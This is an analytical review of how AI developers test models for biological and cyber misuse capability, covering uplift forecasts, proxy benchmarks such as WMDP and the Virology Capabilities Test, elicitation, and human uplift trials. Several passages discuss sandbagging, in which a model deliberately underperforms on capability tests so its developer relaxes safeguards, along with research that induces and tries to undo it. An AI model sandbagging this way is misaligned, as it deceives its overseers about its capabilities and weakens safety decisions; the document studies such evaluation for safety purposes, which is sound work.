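To use invented numbers, past trials might give the equation U = 0.4 + 0.02 × the biology exam score, and a developer might decide to investigate any model with a predicted uplift of 2 or more. The developer would then skip the trial for a model that scores 70, which has a predicted uplift of 1.8, but run one for a model that scores 82, which has a predicted uplift of 2.04. Vaccaro and colleagues would also spot-check some models below the limit with human trials.

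There are far too few published results to fit such an equation. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people using language models on harmful tasks. Four of them, including the only one on cyber attack, don't give the figures needed to calculate uplift. The other five provide nine uplift ratios, because some tested several models. For seven of those ratios, the developer did not report how many people took part, so a forecaster can't tell how much weight to give them.

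The evaluations also gave participants different tasks, including drafting plans to acquire a bioweapon, doing research tasks and trying to reconstruct a virus. Claude Opus 4 has a ratio of 2.5 on acquisition plans and 1.82 on virus reconstruction. Its benchmark scores are the same in both cases, so the equation would predict the same uplift. A separate equation for each task would solve this, but there are only three ratios for virus reconstruction. Fitting a straight line to even a single benchmark means estimating two numbers, which leaves almost no data to check the fit.

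More trials won't help much unless they use comparable measures. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between help with writing an attack plan from scratch and help with improving an existing one, and looks for a meaningful gain in at least one stage of the plan. This is a sensible way to look for danger, but its results could not be used in the same equation as a ratio of overall scores.

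Because uplift is the ratio of scores with AI to scores without it, it depends partly on how hard the testers made the task. If nobody can do the task without AI and some people can with it, uplift is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model needs the closest scrutiny, but a regression can't use an infinite value. If people already score 50 per cent unaided, uplift can't exceed 2 however good the model is.

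Adding more benchmarks would not necessarily improve the forecast. Models that do well on one general benchmark tend to do well on others, and a single underlying ability explains about 80 per cent of the differences in their scores. So with so few trials, a forecaster could hardly tell which benchmark mattered. Each new leading model is also likely to score higher than any model in the earlier trials, so the forecast would have to extrapolate beyond the data.

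### How long might a crossing go unnoticed?

If a forecast is wrong, a model may cross a threshold before anyone expects it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how far models might then advance before a test revealed the danger. They place danger on a single scale, y, and give the tests at each level a sensitivity, r(y). If the threshold is at y* and the best model has reached y, the chance that no test has yet shown the crossing is:

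chance of missing it = e^−(total sensitivity of the tests between y* and y)

In an illustrative example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. If sensitivity is 2 at every level, testers notice that models have crossed the threshold 0.5 units late on average. If sensitivity is 0.5, they notice about 1.5 units late, and there is an 8 per cent chance (e^−2.5) that they still haven't noticed when models reach the top of the scale.

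The result is much worse if the developer has few tests for very dangerous models. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to 41 per cent for the weaker set of tests, compared with 9 per cent for the stronger one. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, the chance is above 80 per cent for both sets. Testers therefore need to build tests for capabilities above the threshold before any model can pass them. AISI's cyber suite had few such tasks when Mythos Preview arrived.

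Bova and colleagues assume that tests never give false alarms and that danger rises along one scale. Their formula also treats each test as an independent chance of discovery. But many tests may fail for the same reason, such as a low token limit or a model that deliberately underperforms. More tests with the same flaw would then reduce the risk much less than the formula predicts.

The time between tests adds to the delay. If a developer tests every six months, a cyber horizon that doubles every 8 months will grow about 1.7 times between tests. With a doubling time of 4.7 months it will grow about 2.4 times, and with 2.9 months about 4.2 times. If the developer bases its safety margin on the slowest trend, a model may cross the threshold before the next test.

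### Using forecasts to decide when to test

Vaccaro and colleagues think a forecast needs only to be good enough to show when a human trial is worth running. This standard is much easier to meet than the one for replacing trials altogether, which they do not propose. If the forecast is too high, the developer pays for an unnecessary trial, but the trial's result corrects the mistake.

If the forecast is too low, however, the developer doesn't run the test and nothing corrects the mistake. A developer that postpones a test relies on the forecast as much as one that never runs it, though for a shorter time. In the cyber case, AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 anyway and found that they had exceeded its trend. If it had used the 8-month trend to schedule its next test, it might have found out much later.

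Forecasts are therefore safer as a reason to test early than as a reason to wait. A developer that tests at fixed intervals can keep that schedule but test sooner if the fastest plausible trend would cross the capability threshold before the next test. Once a model exists, the developer should use its benchmark scores instead of forecasts based on release dates. It should run those benchmarks with a generous token limit, since a low limit can hide a year's progress.

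Using a forecast to trigger tests works best for cyber attack, where the developer can run a realistic test in a closed network. In biology, the forecast can only trigger a trial on a safe proxy task, so both the forecast and the trial may miss an error in the proxy. Spot checks on models with low predicted uplift would at least show whether the regression predicts trial results. They would also supply some of the data the regression lacks, provided developers used the same tasks and published the results.

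## Can harmless tasks stand in for harmful ones?

In biology, both forecasts and uplift trials rely on proxy tasks, so their value depends on how well the proxy represents the dangerous task.

### How testers build a proxy task

Testers remove whatever makes the dangerous task hazardous. They may keep only the background knowledge it requires, or the problems that come up in the laboratory. They may also apply the same technique to a harmless organism, or test one component of the task on its own.

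Knowledge questions are the easiest harmless tasks to use. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a widely used benchmark, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous material out of training data, the biology questions cover knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself.

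A model can sometimes pick the right option without knowing the subject, for example because the wrong options look unlikely. *Deep Ignorance* therefore also uses a version of 1,076 questions in which the model is never shown the options together, and the researchers calculate the probability it assigns to each answer separately. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that scores can also mislead because the model may have met similar questions in training, and because some tests on genetic sequences can be solved from simple features such as sequence length. The same test may then measure biological skill in one model and pattern matching in another.

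Troubleshooting questions are closer to laboratory work. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes TroubleshootingBench, a set of these questions built by OpenAI. Biologists with doctorates wrote down procedures that they had used themselves and that could not be found online. They then wrote three questions about each procedure. In each question, someone performs a step wrongly, the experiment goes badly, and the model has to work out why. Many of the mistakes concern physical technique, which written instructions often leave out. After checks, OpenAI kept 52 procedures.

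For its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta and outside experts chose 15 low-risk organisms with properties similar to those of dangerous ones. They wrote 60 full procedures for obtaining, growing and scaling up these organisms, then used the procedures to create 400 multiple-choice questions, some of which require the model to spot a missing step. This let Meta test detailed practical knowledge without writing a manual for a dangerous organism.

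Testers can also use a stand-in organism in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The stand-in was a modified adeno-associated virus, which researchers use to carry genes into cells and which is not known to cause disease. Participants received only the goal of each task, so they had to find a method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

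Component tasks are common in cyber testing. Meta used ten practice machines from Hack The Box, an online platform where people learn to break into computers. The testers divided each break-in into steps, and when a model failed a step, they gave it the correct result so it could attempt the next one. For biology, *ABC-Bench* recommends giving the model realistic tools, covering a range of skills, and checking its output with software so that the score does not depend on a grader's opinion.

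Each of these designs leaves something out, and experts have to judge whether the omission matters. For example, a harmless virus might be easier to grow than a dangerous one.

### When is a pass or a failure informative?

Failing a proxy task rules out a dangerous capability only if any model with that capability could pass the proxy. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that this inference breaks down if there is an unexpected route to the same goal. Suppose a model fails a test of writing code that exploits a software flaw. An attacker could still use the model to write a message that tricks an employee into giving away a password, which does not require the skill that was tested.

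Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think testers could justify this assumption for misuse by people if they understand the threats as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, which might find methods that no human would use. Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will always miss some strategies, and ask testers to show that they are about as good at finding strategies as the attackers they have in mind. This standard is easier to meet, but still hard when the attacker has the resources of a state.

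To show that a model has a capability, testers need a proxy task that a model is very unlikely to pass without it. Component tasks often don't meet this requirement. On Meta's practice machines, four models each completed between 41 and 54 per cent of the intermediate steps on average, but none took over any machine.

An invented example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose testers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. The table shows how they should revise that estimate after the model takes one of three proxy tests.

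| Proxy | Capable models that pass | Other models that pass | Chance of capability after a failure | Chance of capability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with no other route to the goal | 95% | 40% | 2% | 37% |
| Easy, with another route to the goal | 70% | 40% | 11% | 30% |
| Hard | 60% | 5% | 10% | 75% |

If models can reach the goal only by using the skill that the easy proxy tests, failing that proxy is very reassuring. If some capable models can reach the goal without that skill, the risk remaining after a failure is more than five times as high. The hard proxy is much better for showing that a capability is present, but failing it is less reassuring because many capable models fail it too. A developer that wants to test for both the presence and the absence of a capability will usually need more than one proxy.

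### Does the Virology Capabilities Test meet either condition?

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), one of the best-known troubleshooting tests, measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virology experiments. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. Each question is multiple-choice and may have several correct answers, which makes guessing harder. With five options, a guess succeeds 20 per cent of the time if exactly one is correct, but only about 3 per cent of the time if any combination may be correct, because there are then 31 possible answers.

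Many of the original questions include images from the laboratory, so Meta and OpenAI used a subset of 101 text-only questions for models that can't process images. Reflection AI, a developer that used the test, says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the test covers methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and that it does not measure misuse from start to finish.

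A model arguably must do well on the VCT to be dangerous. Experiments often go wrong, and a novice without an expert to ask would need help working out why. If the novice relies on a model that can't troubleshoot, they will probably not complete the work.

A low score on the test is good evidence against one scenario, in which the model guides a novice through work on a virus, but much weaker evidence against others. The novice could find that help elsewhere, such as in online videos or from another model. A trained virologist might not need it, and might use the model for planning or for obtaining materials. An attacker could also choose a bacterium or a toxin instead of a virus. The test's format also makes a low score harder to interpret, because a model that misses one of several correct answers may get no credit for a suggestion that would have solved a user's problem.

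A high score is far from sufficient. Hong and colleagues point out that tests such as the VCT do not capture the hands-on skill needed to carry out a procedure. The tests also do not show whether a novice can get expert advice from a model. The questions describe the experiment and its result clearly, but a novice may not notice the detail that explains the failure or know to mention it. The test also assumes somebody already has a laboratory and the right materials.

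The VCT is therefore more useful for ruling out a capability than for showing that a model has it. It is becoming less useful for ruling one out too, because several models now score higher than the human experts who took it.

### Can testers measure how similar two tasks are?

Testers usually rely on expert judgement to decide whether a proxy is close enough to the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to put a number on it. They describe each task by 18 features: four about the thinking involved (such as complexity and the expertise required), six about fields of knowledge, four about resources, and four about risk (such as how easily someone could detect the activity). Experts would score the proxy and the target task on each feature and give each feature a weight, according to how much it matters. The similarity index, S, is:

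S = Σwpt / (Σwp × Σwt)

Here p is the proxy's score on a feature, t is the target's score, w is the weight, and Σ means the sum over all 18 features.

The next step is to find out how similar two tasks must be before one predicts the other. Vaccaro and colleagues would measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and calculate how closely the results correlate. They would then fit a curve that gives the probability that a proxy is valid, meaning that it reaches a minimum correlation:

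probability of validity = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁S))

In one illustration, the proxy task is to design a procedure for making a benign protein from mail-order materials, and the target task is to plan how to acquire biological materials that could be misused. The tasks have an assigned similarity of 0.78, which the curve converts into a predicted validity of 0.88.

Vaccaro and colleagues chose the curve's two parameters, β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59, for illustration, and nobody has measured them. With these values, a proxy with a similarity of 0 would have a predicted validity of 0.68, and one with a similarity of 1 would have a predicted validity of 0.91. Most of the 0.88 therefore comes from the value assumed for zero similarity. The 0.88 is the predicted chance that the proxy reaches the minimum correlation, not the chance that it gives the right answer.

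That minimum is low, and Vaccaro and colleagues are inconsistent about it. In the body of the paper, their example of strong prediction is an R² above 0.25, meaning the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in results on tasks outside the data used to fit the prediction. In the appendix, they recommend a correlation of only 0.25. For a straight-line relationship, R² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.25 explains about 6 per cent of the variation, and an R² of 0.25 requires a correlation of 0.5.

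A correlation of 0.5 or 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and on the target would not help much in a decision about a single model. If uplift on both tasks follows a bell curve, a model with above-average uplift on the proxy would also have above-average uplift on the target 67 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.5 and 58 per cent with a correlation of 0.25, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

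The index also has a mathematical flaw. Doubling every weight doubles the numerator but quadruples the denominator, so the similarity halves even though the relative importance of the features is unchanged. Vaccaro and colleagues do not publish the weights behind their 0.78. If every weight is 1, their published scores for the two tasks give a similarity of 0.06 and a predicted validity of 0.70. If every weight is 1/18, so that the weights add up to 1, the same scores give a similarity of 1.08 and a predicted validity of 0.92.

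Cosine similarity, a standard measure, fixes this flaw. It treats the two lists of scores as vectors and divides by their lengths instead of their sums, and it does not change with the scale of the weights. With equal weights, it gives 0.90 for the two tasks. But nearly all the remaining difference comes from the four risk features, and without them the similarity rises to 0.99. A proxy therefore scores lower on the index largely because it is less dangerous than its target, which is the reason for using a proxy. A similarity of 0.99 is also hard to believe for tasks as different as designing a laboratory procedure and planning an acquisition, so the other 14 features are probably too coarse.

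Vaccaro and colleagues present all this as an example for others to refine, and say that the features and weights need testing. The harder problem is that the curve requires results from the target tasks, which nobody can collect for a bioweapon. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking whether a proxy predicts results on other tasks that resemble the target. For instance, testers could treat work on a harmless virus as the dangerous task and see how well a written test predicts the results. They should stop using the written test if it fails, but even if it succeeds, they still have to assume that the relationship holds for a dangerous virus.

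### Why a model may score below its ability

Even a well-chosen proxy can mislead if the model's score understates its ability. The most common reason is weak elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the figures behind the twentyfold gain on a cyber benchmark that Shah and colleagues mention. In the first tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of software flaws of one type. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

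Small choices in how a test is run can also matter. Meta found that its model did best on written biology and chemistry questions when it received no general instructions beforehand. The number of attempts also affects the score, and a real attacker may be able to keep trying. For its cyber exercises, Meta gave each model ten attempts and counted a success if any worked. Wallace and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's openly available model, gpt-oss, would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve three quarters of a set written for professionals. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but would risk discovery on a live system.

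In those exercises, gpt-oss mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with security. It spent too long on slow commands, had trouble using its tools and dropped promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better supporting software might help, so the poor scores are weaker evidence of limited ability than if the failures had come from missing technical knowledge.

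Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. They go too far when they say that tests do not provide strong evidence that a capability is absent. Tests do provide it when a model is weak enough to leave a wide margin of safety, as with GPT-2, an early language model that Clymer and colleagues give as an example.

Refusals can also look like inability. On a set of long-form questions about the stages of a biological attack, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy not to refuse and to do better at biology, and that copy scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. Some refusals are harder to spot. Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes responded to a hacking exercise with general advice instead of attempting it, which may partly explain why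 it solved none of the hard exercises. Harmless proxies are less prone to this problem. Of OpenAI's four main biology tests, only the one about attacks produced many refusals.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) defines it as strategic underperformance that depends on the situation, which distinguishes it from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds. For example, if a model recognised a test of its hacking ability, it might fail deliberately so that its developer would relax the safeguards.

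Researchers usually study sandbagging by inducing it, either by telling a model to underperform or by training it to reveal a skill only after a password. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which researchers measured models on a general knowledge exam and then told them to aim for particular scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible. This shows that models can control how well they appear to do, but not that they would do so unasked. Other researchers have seen models deliberately underperform without being told to, though only in controlled settings. None of these experiments shows how often models sandbag in developers' own safety tests.

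### Can further training reveal the missing ability?

The usual remedy for all three problems is extra training on the proxy task, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. A model that already has a skill should need only a few examples to show it, far fewer than a model that lacks the skill. According to *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), training on worked examples already brings out hidden abilities when testers can access a model's parameters. The study used models that researchers had deliberately made to sandbag.

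OpenAI tried much heavier training on gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing. They rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests and trained it to use a web browser, answer biology questions and find deliberate mistakes in laboratory procedures. Refusals fell to nearly zero and scores rose on many of the biology tests. But the model fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for this. This failure is much better evidence of a real limit than a failure without training would have been.

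The training made little difference on cyberattack tasks. The model had not been refusing them, and web browsing rarely helped it. It had also already been trained extensively to use tools, so there may have been less hidden ability to bring out.

The training method affects how strongly a failure suggests that a model lacks a capability. Clymer and colleagues prefer training on worked examples because it directly shows the model what success looks like. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that never tries the right approach may fail to improve even though it could have used that approach. OpenAI also tested training on worked examples for cyber attack, which produced gains of at most four percentage points.

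Somebody must be able to write the worked examples, and Barnett and Thiergart note that testers cannot do this for methods humans have not discovered. OpenAI's training data, for instance, contained no real zero-days. Further training is therefore more convincing for known routes to harm, such as making an existing pathogen, than for new ones.

Training on a proxy also makes a pass harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the test rather than the underlying skill. OpenAI's training data included the WMDP biology and chemistry questions, so a high WMDP score would have been very weak evidence of that skill. Testers should keep some tasks out of training and use them for the final measurement. OpenAI did this for cyberattacks, training the model on easier exercises and keeping the professional ones for the test.

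Outside testers often can't retrain a model, since they may only be able to send it questions. Meta had full access to Code World Model but did not retrain it to be more dangerous, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak for a model that anyone can download, because a single expert could retrain it and share the result with people who lack those skills. Meta acknowledges that this kind of training would be valuable and plans to explore it.

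Developers can check whether their training would uncover sandbagging by having one team train a copy of the model to hide a harmless skill. A second team, which doesn't know how the skill was hidden, then tries to recover it. If the second team fails, the original model's failure on a dangerous-capability proxy gives little reassurance. Success shows that the method works against at least one kind of concealment, though a model that learned to underperform on its own might do so differently. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* also warns that a bad actor could use the same research to train a model whose sandbagging is harder to undo.

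## What do uplift studies show about the gap between test scores and real harm?

In most scenarios for biological misuse, a model that passes a proxy task is dangerous only if a person can act on its answers. Uplift studies test this by comparing volunteers who have an AI system with volunteers who don't. The tasks are still harmless, but the volunteers have to decide what to ask, judge the answers and carry out the work.

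### How an uplift study works

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring the performance of people alone, the AI system alone, and people working with the AI system. People working alone should have the tools they would have in real life, such as web search. Without them, unaided performance would be artificially low and the AI system would seem more useful than it is. Researchers should also randomly assign who uses the AI system, because volunteers who chose to use it might be more skilled or motivated than the rest.

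Uplift, the ratio of people's scores with and without AI, is 1 if the AI system made no difference and 5 if people did five times as well with it. The AI system's own score helps to show what the person contributed. Vaccaro and colleagues measure this with a synergy ratio, S:

S = score with AI / the higher of the scores for people alone and AI alone

Suppose people score 10 per cent alone, the AI system scores 50 per cent alone, and people using the system score 30 per cent. Uplift is 3, but S is only 0.6, so people would have scored higher by copying the system's answers.

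The uplift ratio is infinite when nobody succeeds without AI, and in a small study this may happen only by chance. If none of ten unaided people succeeds, their true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit). One success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite while providing almost no evidence that AI helped. The difference in percentage points doesn't have this problem, since a rise from 0 to 10 per cent is ten points. It also distinguishes a rise from 1 to 5 per cent from a rise from 10 to 50 per cent, which have the same ratio. Researchers should therefore publish both groups' success rates as well as the ratio.

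Vaccaro and colleagues think safety researchers should worry more about missing a real effect than about announcing one that doesn't exist, which is the main concern in most behavioural research. They want studies to have at least 95 per cent power, meaning a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety (they give 5 as an example). They also object to concluding that a model is safe because a study found "no significant difference", since a small study can easily miss a large effect. To support a claim of safety, researchers should use an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance how much uplift would be acceptable and then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

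### Results of the main studies

The early studies tested planning on paper. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, had small teams plan a biological attack, and OpenAI gave participants written tasks on creating a biological threat. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from the language models of the time. Anthropic published trials of its own models in 2025. It has since also tested scientists with doctorates, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

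Three larger trials followed in 2026. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Hong and colleagues put novices in a real laboratory. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues ran a trial of cyber skills for the UK AI Security Institute (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

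| Study | Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Plan a biological attack | Small teams | No significant difference in how workable the plans were |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Written tasks on creating a biological threat | 100 biology experts and students | Small gains, not statistically significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 (ratios from Vaccaro and colleagues) | Plan how to acquire a bioweapon; reconstruct a virus on paper | Small groups, often of unreported size | With Claude Opus 4, 2.5 times the unaided score on acquisition and 1.82 times on reconstruction |
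| Anthropic, 2026 (as reported by Hindustan Times) | Write procedures for complex virology experiments | Scientists with doctorates | Faster and better work than with the internet alone, but critical errors in every procedure |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight sets of computer-based biology tasks | 57 novices | Accuracy rose from about 5 to over 17 per cent |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory tasks that model making a virus | 153 novices | 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6 per cent without |
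| Aguirre and colleagues | Three cyberattack exercises, each with many stages | 157 people of varied skill | Mostly no significant effect on completing an attack |

In the 2026 trials, AI helped people much more with computer-based biology problems than with finishing a long practical task. The null results from 2024 are of little use today because the models were much weaker then.

In the cyber trial, almost nobody completed the two harder attacks with or without AI, so those exercises could hardly show any uplift. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices got most of the benefit in the first few questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue, which is different from making them better at every stage.

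The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, before the release of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Both models have completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network by themselves. If a model can carry out an attack without a skilled user, uplift among novices is no longer the best measure of the danger.

Safeguards also affect the result. Half of Aguirre's participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those people needed three or more further attempts. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Leaving out safeguards brings a trial closer to measuring the model's underlying capability, but makes it a worse guide to what an ordinary user can do with a released model.

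### Novices, experts and models on virology questions

Ten of Zhang's participants, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the question-based tests over two months. Each alternated between working with and without AI, so differences in ability should largely cancel out. Another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience did the long coding tasks, each either with AI or without.

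On the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test described in the previous section, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it. This is a 5.4-fold uplift, partly because the unaided score was barely better than guessing. Novices with AI also scored slightly higher than expert virologists without it, who scored 22.2 per cent. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, which makes the comparison less impressive.

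Hindustan Times reports scores of 55 to 61 per cent for the latest models on their own, roughly double the score of Zhang's AI-assisted novices, who used older models. The novices also often scored lower than the models they were using. On a molecular biology test, for example, they scored 25.3 per cent with AI, while a model alone scored 49.2 per cent, a synergy ratio of about 0.5. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The novices did improve on the models' results on Humanity's Last Exam, where they scored 27.8 per cent with AI and the best model scored 21.1 per cent alone.

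Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate across all the tests, but that number is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer. An accuracy of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18 per cent, so accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. This is still a large effect, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1.

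AI did not help on a virology task that took up to 13 hours. Participants scored 58.2 per cent without AI and 53.4 per cent with it. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, and they suspect this removed most of the searching that AI would have made easier. If they are right, the uplift on other tasks may come largely from help with finding information, and an attacker who already has the right paper would gain much less. However, they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is less reliable than the others.

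### What happened in the laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial reported by Hong and colleagues from June to August 2025. Participants had at most two weeks' experience with the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related subjects, so they probably knew more biology than the average person.

Every participant took a four-hour course in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, but they could attempt each one as often as they liked. The staff who scored their samples did not know which group had produced them.

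The main outcome was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling two rings of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The uplift, which is the ratio of these two rates, was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI making people much less likely to finish, or more than twice as likely.

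Here are these results beside the virology scores from Zhang and colleagues:

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Completing all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The participants and tasks differed, so the gap between the first row and the others only roughly measures how much a written test exaggerates practical help. But better models can't explain the gap, because participants in both studies used much the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading reasoning model in an earlier study had outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on the test.

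The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, which people with AI finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, of whom 79.7 per cent succeeded with AI and 62.5 per cent without. That comparison is weaker, though, because the help people were getting may have affected whether they dropped out. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which increases the chance that one will look significant by luck.

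The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except finishing the DNA assembly. This suggests that AI helped people get started and make progress even when they didn't finish. However, the 21 results are not independent evidence, since anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones.

After the trial, the researchers combined results from all five laboratory tasks in a statistical model. The model allowed for differences in skill between participants and assumed that AI's effects on different tasks were related, so that results from tasks with many successes could inform estimates for tasks with few. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated an uplift of 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helped.

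This is the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. The estimate also depends most on the easier tasks, because few people completed the hard ones. Hong and colleagues warn that it may not be suitable for the worst case, in which a more skilled user has better software and tools.

### Could the trial have missed a real effect?

The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of people without AI and 40.4 per cent of people with it to complete the core tasks. At those rates, a study with about 75 people per group would have had a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12 and 27 per cent. Both the researchers and the panel forecast rates that were far too high, and wrongly expected AI to more than double the completion rate.

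So few participants succeeded that one or two lucky ones could swing the result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group's success rate would have been 7.8 per cent and the uplift 1.18.

The number of people needed in each group, n, is roughly:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

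Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The value of z₁ depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm (1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level), and z₂ depends on the desired power (0.84 for 80 per cent). To detect a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, researchers would need 7.85 × 0.176 / 0.00436, or roughly 320 people per group, about four times as many as the trial had. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, but they would still have needed about 250 per group.

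A large uplift is much easier to detect. If AI raised the success rate fivefold, from 6.6 to 33 per cent, a two-sided test would need about 53 people per group for 95 per cent power. The trial was therefore large enough to detect the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, and its confidence interval rules out an effect that large, but not a doubling. A government that had decided beforehand to accept any uplift below fivefold could treat the trial as evidence of safety for these tasks and models, but not if its limit were twofold.

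A larger trial would be hard to organise. According to METR (2026), the existing one took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and the main obstacle to running more is a shortage of people who can manage them well, rather than cost. An easier task would produce more successes and need fewer participants, but it would be less like the dangerous one. Counting completed steps avoids some of this trade-off because researchers can learn from participants who never finish.

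### Did the models give bad advice?

One possible reason AI helped so little is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Someone may read a perfect description of how to keep cells free of contamination and still contaminate them. In that case, improving the written advice would make little difference. But newer models might help much more if the problem was that the models' advice was wrong.

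SecureBio and RAND looked for an explanation in the participants' conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that the models often gave incorrect advice, and conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. The advice became more accurate overall between mid-2025 and 2026. In one comparison, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for assembling them, while a 2026 model gets both right.

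Laboratory results support this explanation, at least for DNA assembly. Participants had to choose from 17 fragments and select suitable materials, and the models often invented sequences or recommended the wrong products. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without it, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

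More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected. This task had seemed likely to depend on tacit knowledge, since scientists usually learn sterile technique from a mentor. DNA assembly and virus production were harder than expected. This suggests that a lack of manual skill was not the only problem, since it should have made growing cells harder too.

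Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from a written description. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded an image to a model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

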